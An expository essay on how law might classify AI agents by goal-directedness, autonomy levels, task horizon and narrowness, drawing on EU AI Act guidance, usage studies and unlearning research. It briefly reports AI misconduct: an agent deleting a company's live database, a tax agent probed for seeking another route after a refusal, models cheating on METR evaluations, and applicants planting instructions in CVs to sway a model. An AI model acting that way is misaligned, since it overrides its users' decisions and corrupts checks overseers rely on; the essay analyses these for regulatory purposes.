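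A court can also decide whether to treat certain conduct as intentional for one claim without classifying the product, and another court may decide differently for another purpose. A register of AI agents needs a single classification for each product, which the company has to know before it starts selling.

Still, some of the evidence that persuades a court is available before a product is released. Anyone with access to the tax product could run an experiment like the one with the failing web server, refusing to approve a return and watching whether the product stops or looks for another way to submit it. Gervais and Nay suggest that if a company in a high-risk field declines to run such tests, a court may infer that it knew of the danger. The test concerns one named goal, filing the return, and one named obstacle, a person's refusal, so the tester doesn't have to measure goal-directedness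 in general. Current methods are good enough for a statute that relies on tests of this kind, but not for one that imposes duties on every system whose goal-directedness exceeds some number.

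## Can autonomy be graded into legal levels?

Autonomy looks easier to grade than goal-directedness, because an inspector can often see whether a person approves what a system does. Engineers have graded machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Several groups have now proposed scales for AI agents. A legislature could attach heavier duties to the higher levels, but it would first have to choose among scales that measure different things.

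### What the scales measure

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy on five levels by the role its user plays. It illustrates each level with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises pages on request |
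| 2 | Collaborator | Both edit a shared plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or shut it off |

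The model, the tools and the computer are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make independently of the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also separate autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends partly on an agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

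Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from 0 to 5, in steps adapted from the driving levels, and give separate grades for efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The efficacy grade depends on how much an agent can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for efficacy. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy because it needs a person to start each task, and 2 for efficacy because it can influence what people think and do.

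ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, defines seven levels of automation. Levels 0 to 5 run from no automation to full automation, where a system performs its whole mission without outside intervention. The standard reserves the word "autonomy" for level 6, where a system can change its own goals or its intended domain of use without outside control.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from interface, a think tank, sets out five levels of autonomy designed to help courts decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. Each level combines the range of tasks an agent handles, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. This makes some systems hard to place, such as an auction bidding bot, which would rank low because it does a single task but high because it works unsupervised.

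A level's number means little unless its scale is named. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey that compares several scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

### One coding agent under two settings

The table grades a coding agent that plans its own work and runs commands on a company's servers under two settings. In one, the user must approve every command, and in the other, the user approves none. The grades are based on the wording of each scale. None of them is official, and another reader could grade several entries one level higher or lower.

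| Scale | Every command approved | No command approved |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, user's role | 1 or 4 | 4, or 5 if the user cannot give input |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | 2 | 4 |
| The same, efficacy | 3 | Unclear |
| The same, goal complexity | 4 | 4 |
| The same, generality | 3 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2 (partial automation) | 4 or 5 (high or full automation) |
| Soder and colleagues, liability | 3 or 4 | Probably 5 |

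The first row is hard to classify because the agent with approvals combines features of different levels. It takes no action without consent, like a level 1 agent, but like a level 4 agent, it does its own planning and its user acts as an approver. Switching the approvals off does not clearly raise it to level 5, because users at that level have no way to give input, and coding agents generally let the user type a correction, even if nobody does. On one reading, then, the agent is at level 4 under both settings.

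Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grade distinguishes simulated environments, environments that an agent affects only through people, and physical environments. An agent that needs a user's approval for each command acts through a person, but one that changes live servers without approval fits none of the three categories, because it acts directly and doesn't handle physical objects. The Replit agent that deleted a company's live database is an example. A legislature could close this gap by adding a fourth category for live digital systems.

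The scales differ most on where autonomy begins. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the coding agent is automated rather than autonomous at both settings, because it cannot change its own goals or domain of use. Under the AI Act, even a spam filter has some autonomy. A statute on "autonomous AI systems" would cover the coding agent at both settings if it used the Act's meaning, but at neither if it used the standard's.

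### What users do with the settings

Users can change the approval setting after they get the product, and many do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

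Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible because someone who has just approved a step has little reason to interrupt it. But about 91% of experienced users' turns contain no interruption, and one cannot tell from the counts whether the user was watching closely in those turns or had left the room.

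The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably do not explain all of it. Users may have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (requests by a model to use a tool) from customers who build products on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of those for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are rough because Claude itself classified the calls and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

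Claude scored groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. Sending meeting reminders got 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records got 3.2 and 4.4. If duties rose with autonomy alone, sending reminders would carry more duties than retrieving medical records.

A regulator who assigned an autonomy level at sale would have to base it on one setting. If the regulator chose the default, the company could change it with an update. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode the agent works without asking the user about each step, and software tries to block harmful actions. A level based on the default in February would have been out of date by the end of the summer. Choosing the setting used most often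 would be no better, because it differs between customers and changes as each customer gains experience.

Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and testers may be less careful than people working on their own projects. But even if real users refused three times as often, most of the dangerous commands would get through. Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear users down, but wants more independent evidence that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

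This is a problem for any scale that treats human approval as the mark of a tightly supervised system. On most of the scales, the coding agent gets a lower autonomy grade if a person approves every command, but that setting may be less safe than one in which no person approves anything. The scales also have no obvious place for software that checks an agent on the user's behalf. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, but only if that agent made the original request.

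### Certificates that set a ceiling

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would avoid the problem of choosing a typical setting. A certificate states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will behave at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, then runs its own private tests. If the developer later adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, it has to renew the certificate, though renewal could be faster for a minor change.

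If users can turn a product's approvals off, the body should certify it with approvals turned off. The certificate then stays accurate however many customers do so. But a product whose users nearly always keep approvals on gets the same certificate as one that always runs unattended. This rule resembles the FCC's reading of "capacity", but is much easier to defend because it counts only what the product can already do with a change of settings.

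The levels also have to correspond to differences in risk, and Feng and colleagues themselves question whether the top two do. Some AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to earn money unaided as a warning sign. A test for this ability might flag a level 5 agent but not a level 4 agent, only because the level 4 agent was waiting for a user to click. If any user would click, the two agents are about equally dangerous.

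To find an agent's level, they suggest an "assisted evaluation":

1. The evaluator sets a passing score and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user. If it passes, it is at level 5.
2. If it fails, a standby user begins to approve or reject its actions, as at level 4, and the evaluator runs the tasks again.
3. The user becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes. The evaluator then assigns a level from the record of what the user did.

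This procedure confuses autonomy with competence, which Feng and colleagues set out to keep apart. Suppose the passing score is 80%. A coding agent that waits for approval stalls in the first round, then scores 90% once somebody approves its commands, so the evaluator puts it at level 4. A second agent never asks for anything and scores 50% by itself. It reaches 80% only when the user takes over much of the work, so the evaluator puts it at level 2. Once deployed, the second agent would run unattended and get half its tasks wrong, yet it would be certified as the less autonomous of the two. A developer could therefore get a lower level by submitting an agent that performs badly.

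The proposal is an early sketch, and an evaluator could fix this part by recording whether the agent waits for the user, regardless of how well it does the task. That is closer to the proposal's own definition of autonomy, which concerns how far a developer designed an agent to operate without its user.

### Task length as a threshold

A numerical threshold might avoid arguments about which level, defined in words, a system fits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of a system's goals from how long people need to do the tasks it can reliably complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this kind, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A statute could, for example, apply its strict rules to any system with a horizon above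 24 hours.

However, the time horizon does not measure autonomy. Anthropic points out that it describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences, so the coding agent would have the same horizon whether its user approved every command or none. If a regulator looked up the horizon of the underlying model, the tax chatbot and the product that files returns would also get the same number.

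Time horizon estimates are also unstable for the strongest models. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, and it called none of these figures robust. If the legal threshold were 24 hours, the scoring method would determine whether the strict rules applied to this model. As of early October 2026, METR does not appear to have published a later measurement that would settle the question. There is also no neutral way to score cheating for legal purposes. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task, but a regulator would still want to know that the model is willing to get round the rules.

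A legislature could instead measure how long an agent runs without human input, which is closer to what autonomy means. But Anthropic notes that a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, so a better agent could look less autonomous. A developer could also stay below a 30-minute limit by making the agent pause for a click every 29 minutes. Even a short run can do serious harm, since an agent can delete a database in seconds.

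### Is autonomy a matter of degree at all?

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) rejects grading autonomy into levels. After comparing eleven regulatory texts and industry frameworks, it lists "levels of autonomy" among four recurring errors. It argues that a model becomes an agent when a programmer adds a scaffold that runs it in a loop, and that autonomy means commands are executed without a human first confirming the model's output. It also argues that grading chatbots and agents on one scale, by how much a person is present, hides this engineering decision. Osmond and Jego want regulators to look at the code that runs the loop, the system's permissions and the limits on what it can reach.

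They also warn that if a law defines agentic AI as level 4 or 5, it would not cover a level 3 agent, even though that agent has the same kind of loop and tools. Developers would then have a strong incentive to aim for level 3.

A model without a loop differs in kind from one that can run commands, as Osmond and Jego say, but the coding agent has the same loop at both settings, so the loop cannot distinguish them. The confirmation step can, but it is a matter of degree, since a scaffold may require confirmation for payments but not for reading files, or only for commands that affect a live server. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition of agentic AI requires "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree. Their objection is stronger against summarising all these permissions in one number, because two agents at level 4 may need consent for entirely different things. An official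 can also check "asks before every payment" more easily than "level 4".

Levels can also help specify who must do what, which a list of permissions does not. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would accept periodic review for an agent limited to a single automated task, but would have people continuously monitor a highly autonomous one and be able to override it. Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators concentrate at levels 2 and 3 on how the agent decides when to ask for help, and at levels 4 and 5 on long-term planning. Duties need not simply increase with the level, since *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at level 1.

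### Levels for dividing liability

Soder and colleagues use levels of autonomy to divide responsibility between users and developers. They draw on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how a car drives itself. The company responsible for the self-driving system is liable instead. By analogy, users would bear most of the liability for agents at levels 1 to 3, and developers would bear more of it at levels 4 and 5. At level 5, a court or legislature might impose strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it took reasonable care.

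They expect this to encourage developers to build in approval steps, since developers face less liability for a product at a lower level. The experiment with the dangerous commands makes that prospect less attractive, because a developer could add approval requests that hardly anyone reads and then blame the user who clicked to approve.

The opposite problem arises when a user switches the approvals off. The agent's level rises, so liability moves towards the developer because of the user's choice. Soder and colleagues recognise this danger and say that neither side should escape responsibility entirely. They also point out that self-driving cars in Britain need official authorisation and agents do not, so a user has to take more care in choosing an agent. The level doesn't show who switched the approvals off or whether the developer had warned against it, and a court would need to know both.

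Five levels may also be more than liability needs. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user told the system to make money by hacking. In another, the user told it only to make money, and the system chose to hack. In a third, the system chose both the goal and the method. About 50 people read each version and rated, from 0 to 100, how far the user and the AI system caused the losses.

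| Who chose what | User as cause | AI system as cause |
|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 82 | 62 |
| User chose goal, system chose means | 51 | 80 |
| System chose goal and means | 48 | 78 |

The ratings changed sharply when the system chose the means, but hardly at all when it also chose the goal. Carro and Lagnado note that courts often rely on common sense about causes, although lay opinion does not determine the law. If judges and jurors think like the participants, the important boundary is between carrying out a user's method and choosing one. The coding agent chooses its own method at both settings, because it proposes the commands itself. None of these three versions included a user who approved the hacking without reading the request, so the ratings do not show how people would divide the blame in the case that approval steps make most likely.

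## When does an AI system count as narrow?

A company sells software that screens job applications. An employer uploads a job description and CVs, and the software returns a score and a short comment for each applicant. It sends the CVs to a general language model that the company rents from a large AI developer. Most people would call the product narrow because it does one job, but the model can also debug a program, translate a contract or write a sonnet. A statute that gives lighter rules to narrow systems has to specify whether narrowness depends on what the company sells the product for, what users can get it to do, or what the model can do.

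### Purpose, access and ability

The recruitment product is narrow in its stated purpose and in the access it gives to the model, but not in the model's ability.

| What is narrow | In the recruitment product | What it takes to widen it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The website and manual describe only the screening of applicants | New wording | The company's documents |
| Access | A standing instruction, a filter on requests and a form that takes only CVs | A change to the software, or a user who gets past the limits | The software and its settings |
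| Ability | Not narrow, because the model can do many unrelated tasks | Nothing | Tests of the model |

Limits on access vary in strength. A model usually follows a standing text instruction to discuss only job applications, but an applicant could write a contrary instruction into her CV. A stronger limit would be code that discards any model output except a number from 1 to 10. The employer could then get only a score from the product, whatever a CV contained, although the applicant's instruction might still raise her own score.

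A narrow product can still be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, as the recruitment product is. The Act exempts systems from the high-risk category if they perform only a narrow procedural task, which is a much smaller kind of narrowness. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) gives examples from recruitment, such as putting CV data into a standard structure, detecting duplicates and planning interviews. Software that scores or ranks applicants does not qualify. The same rented model could do all of these jobs with different instructions, so the exemption depends on how narrow the system's purpose is, not on what the model is able to do.

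Even exempt tasks can affect who gets a job. If the software treats two applicants with the same name as one person and deletes a CV, it has rejected one of them. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, wants the Commission to stress that a system that materially influences decisions stays high-risk even if its task appears to fit the exemption.

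### How EU law marks the opposite category

The AI Act has no general category of narrow AI, but Article 3(63) defines the opposite for models, the "general-purpose AI model". Such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be part of many different products. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a model still counts as general-purpose if it is offered for a narrow purpose or with restricted access. This would be true of the large developer's model even if the developer offered it only through the recruitment product.

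The Act therefore regulates the recruitment product and the model inside it separately, and the duties often fall on different companies. The recruitment company has the high-risk duties for its product. The model's developer has to document the model for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer has further duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking these rules, which gives a developer a reason to argue that its model is narrow.

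"Significant generality" is not something an official can look up. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that listing all the capabilities and tasks that make a model general is not feasible. They offer an "indicative criterion" with two conditions instead:

- the developer used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train the model;
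- the model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

For many language models, a developer can estimate the number of operations, $C$, with the formula

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. A model with one billion parameters passes the figure after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose this size because recital 98 of the Act says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general.

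The condition about outputs reflects the Commission's view that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. The Commission also includes models that make images or video from text because people can use them for many visual tasks, although it considers these models narrower.

The criterion creates a presumption that a model's actual abilities can rebut in either direction. The Commission illustrates this with hypothetical models, each trained with $10^{24}$ operations, ten times the criterion's threshold.

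| What the developer trained the model on or for | Output on the list? | The Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Broad text from the internet and other sources | Yes, text | Probably general-purpose |
| Transcribing speech | Yes, text | Narrow if it can only transcribe |
| Reading text aloud | Yes, speech | Narrow if it can only do this |
| Making music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes, sung words | Narrow if it can only make music |
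| Playing chess or video games | No | Narrow |
| Modelling the weather | No | Narrow |

The Commission also gives the example of a model that sharpens images, which it treats as meeting the criterion but exempts as narrow. However, the criterion mentions only images made from text, and this model makes images from other images. The slip doesn't change the result, but it suggests that the exception for narrow ability mostly determines the outcome in such cases.

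### Training compute as evidence of generality

Computing power, or compute, is attractive to a regulator because it is a single number that a developer can estimate from its own records. The developer multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity in use. The developer can also do this before training ends, when nobody can yet test what the finished model can do. A test based on compute is therefore practicable, in Schuett's terms.

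The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality. Compute measures how much training a model received, not how varied that training was. A chess model and a model trained on internet text could receive the same amount of training, and an official could then tell them apart only by looking at what they produce.

Even among language models, a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The Commission's annex describes one model with 3.8 billion parameters that took $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train, and another with 600 million parameters that took $1.3 \times 10^{23}$. Only the smaller model is presumptively general under the criterion, whereas only the larger one would be under a threshold of one billion parameters, as in recital 98. The annex does not report which model can do more.

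The estimate is also approximate. The Commission allows developers a 30% margin of error, so a model reported at $8 \times 10^{22}$ may have taken slightly more than $10^{23}$. A company close to that figure therefore has some room to choose the calculation method that suits it, although it must document its assumptions.

The figure partly reflects a decision about whom to regulate. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that the European Commission's working paper proposed $10^{22}$ operations, a tenth of the final figure. The Commission explains in a footnote that it had based the lower figure partly on models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. It decided that these were not representative of the models the Act should cover. This is a sensible reason to raise the figure, but it does not depend on whether the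 research models were narrow.

A more serious weakness of the compute threshold is that it can miss capable models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can pick up abilities that the teacher needed an enormous amount of training to acquire, yet the Commission does not require the developer to count the compute used to train the teacher. A student could therefore perform a wide range of tasks while staying below $10^{23}$ operations. The Commission could still classify it as general-purpose, because the presumption can be rebutted for models below the threshold too, but somebody would first have to notice the model and test it.

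These faults matter less if the figure only determines which developers have to explain themselves. Suppose the recruitment company trained its own model to transcribe job interviews, using $10^{24}$ operations. The company would learn from the criterion that its model looks general, and could answer by showing that the model only transcribes. An official judging that answer would have to decide how many tasks make "a wide range" and how well a model must do them to be competent, and the guidelines do not settle either question. The Commission says it may use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for this purpose in the future.

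### Stating a narrow purpose

For products, as opposed to models, the AI Act relies mainly on the provider's intended purpose. This test is hard to apply to a general assistant, whose provider may have no particular use in mind. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, such a system is high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses then count as part of its intended purpose. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

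Suppose the large developer also sells its model as an office assistant "for every task in your business". Its terms of service forbid customers to use it for recruitment, but a video on its website shows a manager asking the model to pick the five best applicants. Under paragraph 12, that clause would not help the developer. The Commission says that stating an exclusion is not enough if the provider's examples or general presentation promote the excluded use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials, including contracts, advertising and technical documents.

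This rule would have been useful in California's dispute with Tesla, where the company's marketing contradicted its disclaimers. An official can apply it by reading what the provider has published, without testing the product. But a provider can comply without changing the product. If the developer deletes the video and repeats the exclusion everywhere, the assistant will still rank applicants for any manager who asks. A filter that blocked such requests would be better evidence that the provider meant the exclusion, although paragraph 12 does not require one.

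Paragraph 12 also affects who is responsible when an employer does use the assistant to rank applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose can take on the provider's duties. If the developer has consistently excluded recruitment, the employer has changed the purpose and may have to take on those duties. But if the developer's marketing had already made the assistant high-risk, the employer has not changed its status, and the developer remains the provider of a high-risk system.

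The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, objects in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission has put too much responsibility on the makers of general tools. It argues that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" general-purpose systems as a category. It wants contractual limits to count in a provider's favour. It also wants customers to be responsible when they choose a high-risk use, because the provider may be unable to see or control what they do.

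The claim about eliminating the category is exaggerated, since a provider can keep its assistant out of the high-risk class by consistently excluding the listed uses. But doing so could be expensive. DLA Piper notes that many providers advertise general tools for human resources, legal research and public administration, all of which overlap with listed uses. It reads paragraph 12 as presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks this presumption "may set a high bar". BSA's request for examples of sufficient limits therefore seems reasonable, even though its members would benefit from weaker rules.

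The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT) raises a different concern for small developers in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It asks the Commission to confirm that a narrow product will not become high-risk because of what its underlying general model can do, and that ordinary configuration and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) will not unexpectedly turn a customer into a provider. The draft already seems to support ACT on the first and main point, because paragraph 12 concerns systems that a provider presents as broad. A company that sells only a tool for correcting spelling in job advertisements should not become responsible for high-risk uses because the model it rents could also rank applicants.

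ACT's position is fair to small companies, which cannot change what a rented model knows. It also means that using a more capable model does not by itself change the product's class. The spelling tool's maker could switch to a far more capable model without changing the tool's class, as long as the documents stayed the same.

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, concludes that the draft significantly broadens the high-risk rules in practice. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitral institutions, which administer private alternatives to court proceedings, complained in July 2026 that the draft may assign the duties to the wrong people. An institution may administer a case while an independent tribunal decides it, so it is not obvious which is responsible if the tribunal uses AI.

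### Can a general model be made narrow?

A legislature not satisfied with documents and filters could require the model itself to have narrow abilities. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) investigated how a developer might produce such a model. They note that the best AI systems in any particular field are currently general, and that most specialised models are general models with some extra training. They hope narrow models would have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to understand. Narrow models might also be less likely to escape human control, because acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills.

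The most direct method is to train a model only on the task it is meant to do. To see when this works, Michaud and colleagues gave small neural networks an artificial puzzle. Given a string of zeros and ones, the network must output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Each of four easy versions uses a different set of 4 positions, and a hard version uses all 16.

When training included the easy versions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard version alone learned it within two billion. This is probably because a network that has learned the easy versions can combine their four answers, whereas one that sees only the hard version has to find a pattern across 16 positions at once.

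If screening CVs is like the hard puzzle, a developer could not train a good screening model on CVs alone. The model might first have to learn to read, compare dates and understand what people in different jobs do, and by then it would no longer be very narrow. Michaud and colleagues caution that their puzzle is contrived and that many real tasks may not have this structure. They give the example of self-driving cars, which do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

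A developer could instead start with a general model and remove unneeded skills. One method is pruning, which means deleting parts of the network, such as individual neurons. Pruning would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons, but in the experiments different skills often shared them.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of puzzles, then tried to keep the hard puzzle from one family and remove the hard puzzle from the other. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep, removing as many as they could without permanently losing that skill. Brief further training often brought back part of the unwanted skill as well. This training was too short for a network to learn the puzzle from scratch, so something useful must have survived the deletions. The result depended heavily on each network's random starting values, and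 in some networks the unwanted skill was gone.

Preparing the network before deleting neurons gave a better result. The researchers trained it further on the wanted puzzle, with a penalty that pushed the connections of unneeded neurons towards zero. Afterwards they could not bring back the unwanted skill, however many or few neurons they deleted. This is encouraging evidence that unlearning, the deliberate removal of a skill, can withstand an attempt to reverse it. But the networks were tiny, and the researchers had designed both the wanted and unwanted skills, while nobody has a comparable list of the skills in a commercial language model.

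Michaud and colleagues also tried to specialise a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, in Python code. They deleted between 30% and 80% of the neurons in some of its layers, which made it worse at predicting Python code, and then restored its performance with modest further training on Python. For a given model size and amount of data, this worked better than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama model.

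After the extra training, a model that had lost random neurons did about as well as one that had lost the neurons that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model did not have separate sets of neurons for Python and everything else, or at least that the method could not find them. If so, deleting neurons makes the model smaller without specifically removing its knowledge of medicine or cookery.

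Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned model only on Python, a limitation they acknowledge, so we do not know how much of that other knowledge survived. The experiment shows that a developer can make a general model smaller and keep it good at one task, but not that this removes its other abilities. A recruitment company that pruned its model in this way could truthfully tell a regulator that it had specialised the model for CVs, even if the model could still debug programs.

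A distilled model may be more promising for this purpose. It starts without any skills and sees only the teacher's answers on the narrow task, so it has fewer opportunities to acquire others. The experiments did not test this either. If it is true, there is a trade-off, because the method that produced the better Python model is also more likely to leave old abilities in the model.

The compute figure would not help an official judge whether pruning has made a model narrow. A pruned model keeps parameters from the original training, so the compute spent on them probably still counts. And because the Commission treats code as text, a model that could write only Python would still produce one of the listed outputs, so its developer would have to rely on the exception for narrow ability.

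Michaud and colleagues relate their results to the unsettled question of whether a general model's abilities are a large collection of separate skills or come from a single general method of reasoning. In the first case, a developer should in principle be able to transfer the useful skills to a smaller model and leave out the rest. In the second, a narrow model as good as a general one may be hard to build. The screening product needs a model that can interpret what applicants write about almost any kind of work, so it is a difficult case on either view.

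A developer may do better by planning for removal before training begins. Michaud and colleagues point to gradient routing, which steers different kinds of knowledge into different parts of a network during training so that the developer can later delete one of those parts. The company that trains the model can use this technique, but the recruitment company can't, because it rents the model.

### Models trained on one kind of data

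A model trained from the start only on weather measurements is narrow in a more durable way. It can't write an email because it was never trained on language, so it has no hidden ability that someone could recover by removing a filter or training it a little further. To turn it into an office assistant, a developer would have to train it nearly as much as a new model.

One useful way to compare the kinds of narrowness is by how much further training a system would need to gain an excluded ability. The recruitment product needs none, because removing the filters and the standing instruction is enough. In some of the pruned puzzle networks, a short period of training restored part of the missing skill. The weather model would need almost as much training as a new model. A statute could define a model as narrow in ability if adding an excluded ability would take about as much training as a new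 model would need to learn it.

How narrow a model is depends on how many tasks its training data can teach. Training on one kind of data does not always make a model narrow. For example, training on text produces the most general models there are.

Narrowness does not make a model harmless either. In the United States, a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* recounts that the order set the threshold at $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. These models are much narrower than a chatbot, but their threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a model needs no general knowledge to help design a dangerous organism.

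The recruitment company could also build a model that is narrow in all three senses. It could replace CVs with a form that asks for years of experience, qualifications and languages, and train a small model on past applications to turn the answers into a score. The model could not do anything else. It would still be high-risk under the AI Act, because it ranks job applicants.

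## Why is a tool so easily turned into an agent?

Giving a general model the ability to act takes a few lines of ordinary code and no training, whereas researchers are still working out how to remove skills from such a model. A company can sell a chatbot that only answers questions, and a customer can have it carrying out tasks the same afternoon.

### The loop

In pseudocode, a program written in near-English, the loop inside a scaffold looks like this:

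```
record = [the goal, the list of available operations]
repeat at most 20 times:
    step = model(record)         # ask for the next step
    if step is a final answer:
        show it to the user and stop
    result = carry_out(step)     # perform the operation
    add step and result to record
```

Suppose an accountant puts the tax company's chatbot in this loop and gives it the goal of adding up the receipts in a folder. She allows it only to list files, read text files and run a program that recognises text in pictures.

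| Call | Step the model proposes | Result the code adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folder | train.txt, hotel.txt, lunch.jpg |
| 2 | Read the two text files | €42.50 and €118.00 |
| 3 | Read lunch.jpg as text | Error: not a text file |
| 4 | Run text recognition on lunch.jpg | €16.20 |
| 5 | Final answer: €176.70 | None, because the loop stops |

The program had no information that one receipt was a photograph. The third step failed, the error message went into the record, and on the next call the model proposed another way to read the file. The record is the model's memory between calls, and `carry_out` lets the model act.

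The worst this program can do is get the total wrong. If the accountant adds an operation that submits forms to the tax office, the program can file returns without any change to the loop. She could insert a line that waits for her approval before each step. She could also replace `carry_out(step)` with a line that only displays the step, and the agent would be a tool again.

She could even run the loop by hand, copying each proposed command from an ordinary chatbot into her computer and pasting the result back. The model would receive the same text as it would from the scaffold and could propose the same steps. The scaffold saves her the copying, but she loses the chance to notice a bad step before the computer runs it.

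### From ReAct to a hundred lines

In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google described a method called ReAct, in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and requesting an action, such as a Wikipedia search. A few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make a model follow the format, without further training.

Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar loop and let anyone type in a goal. By default it asked for approval before each action, but users could turn this off with a "continuous" mode. The program attracted a lot of attention but often achieved little because it repeated steps or lost track of what it was doing.

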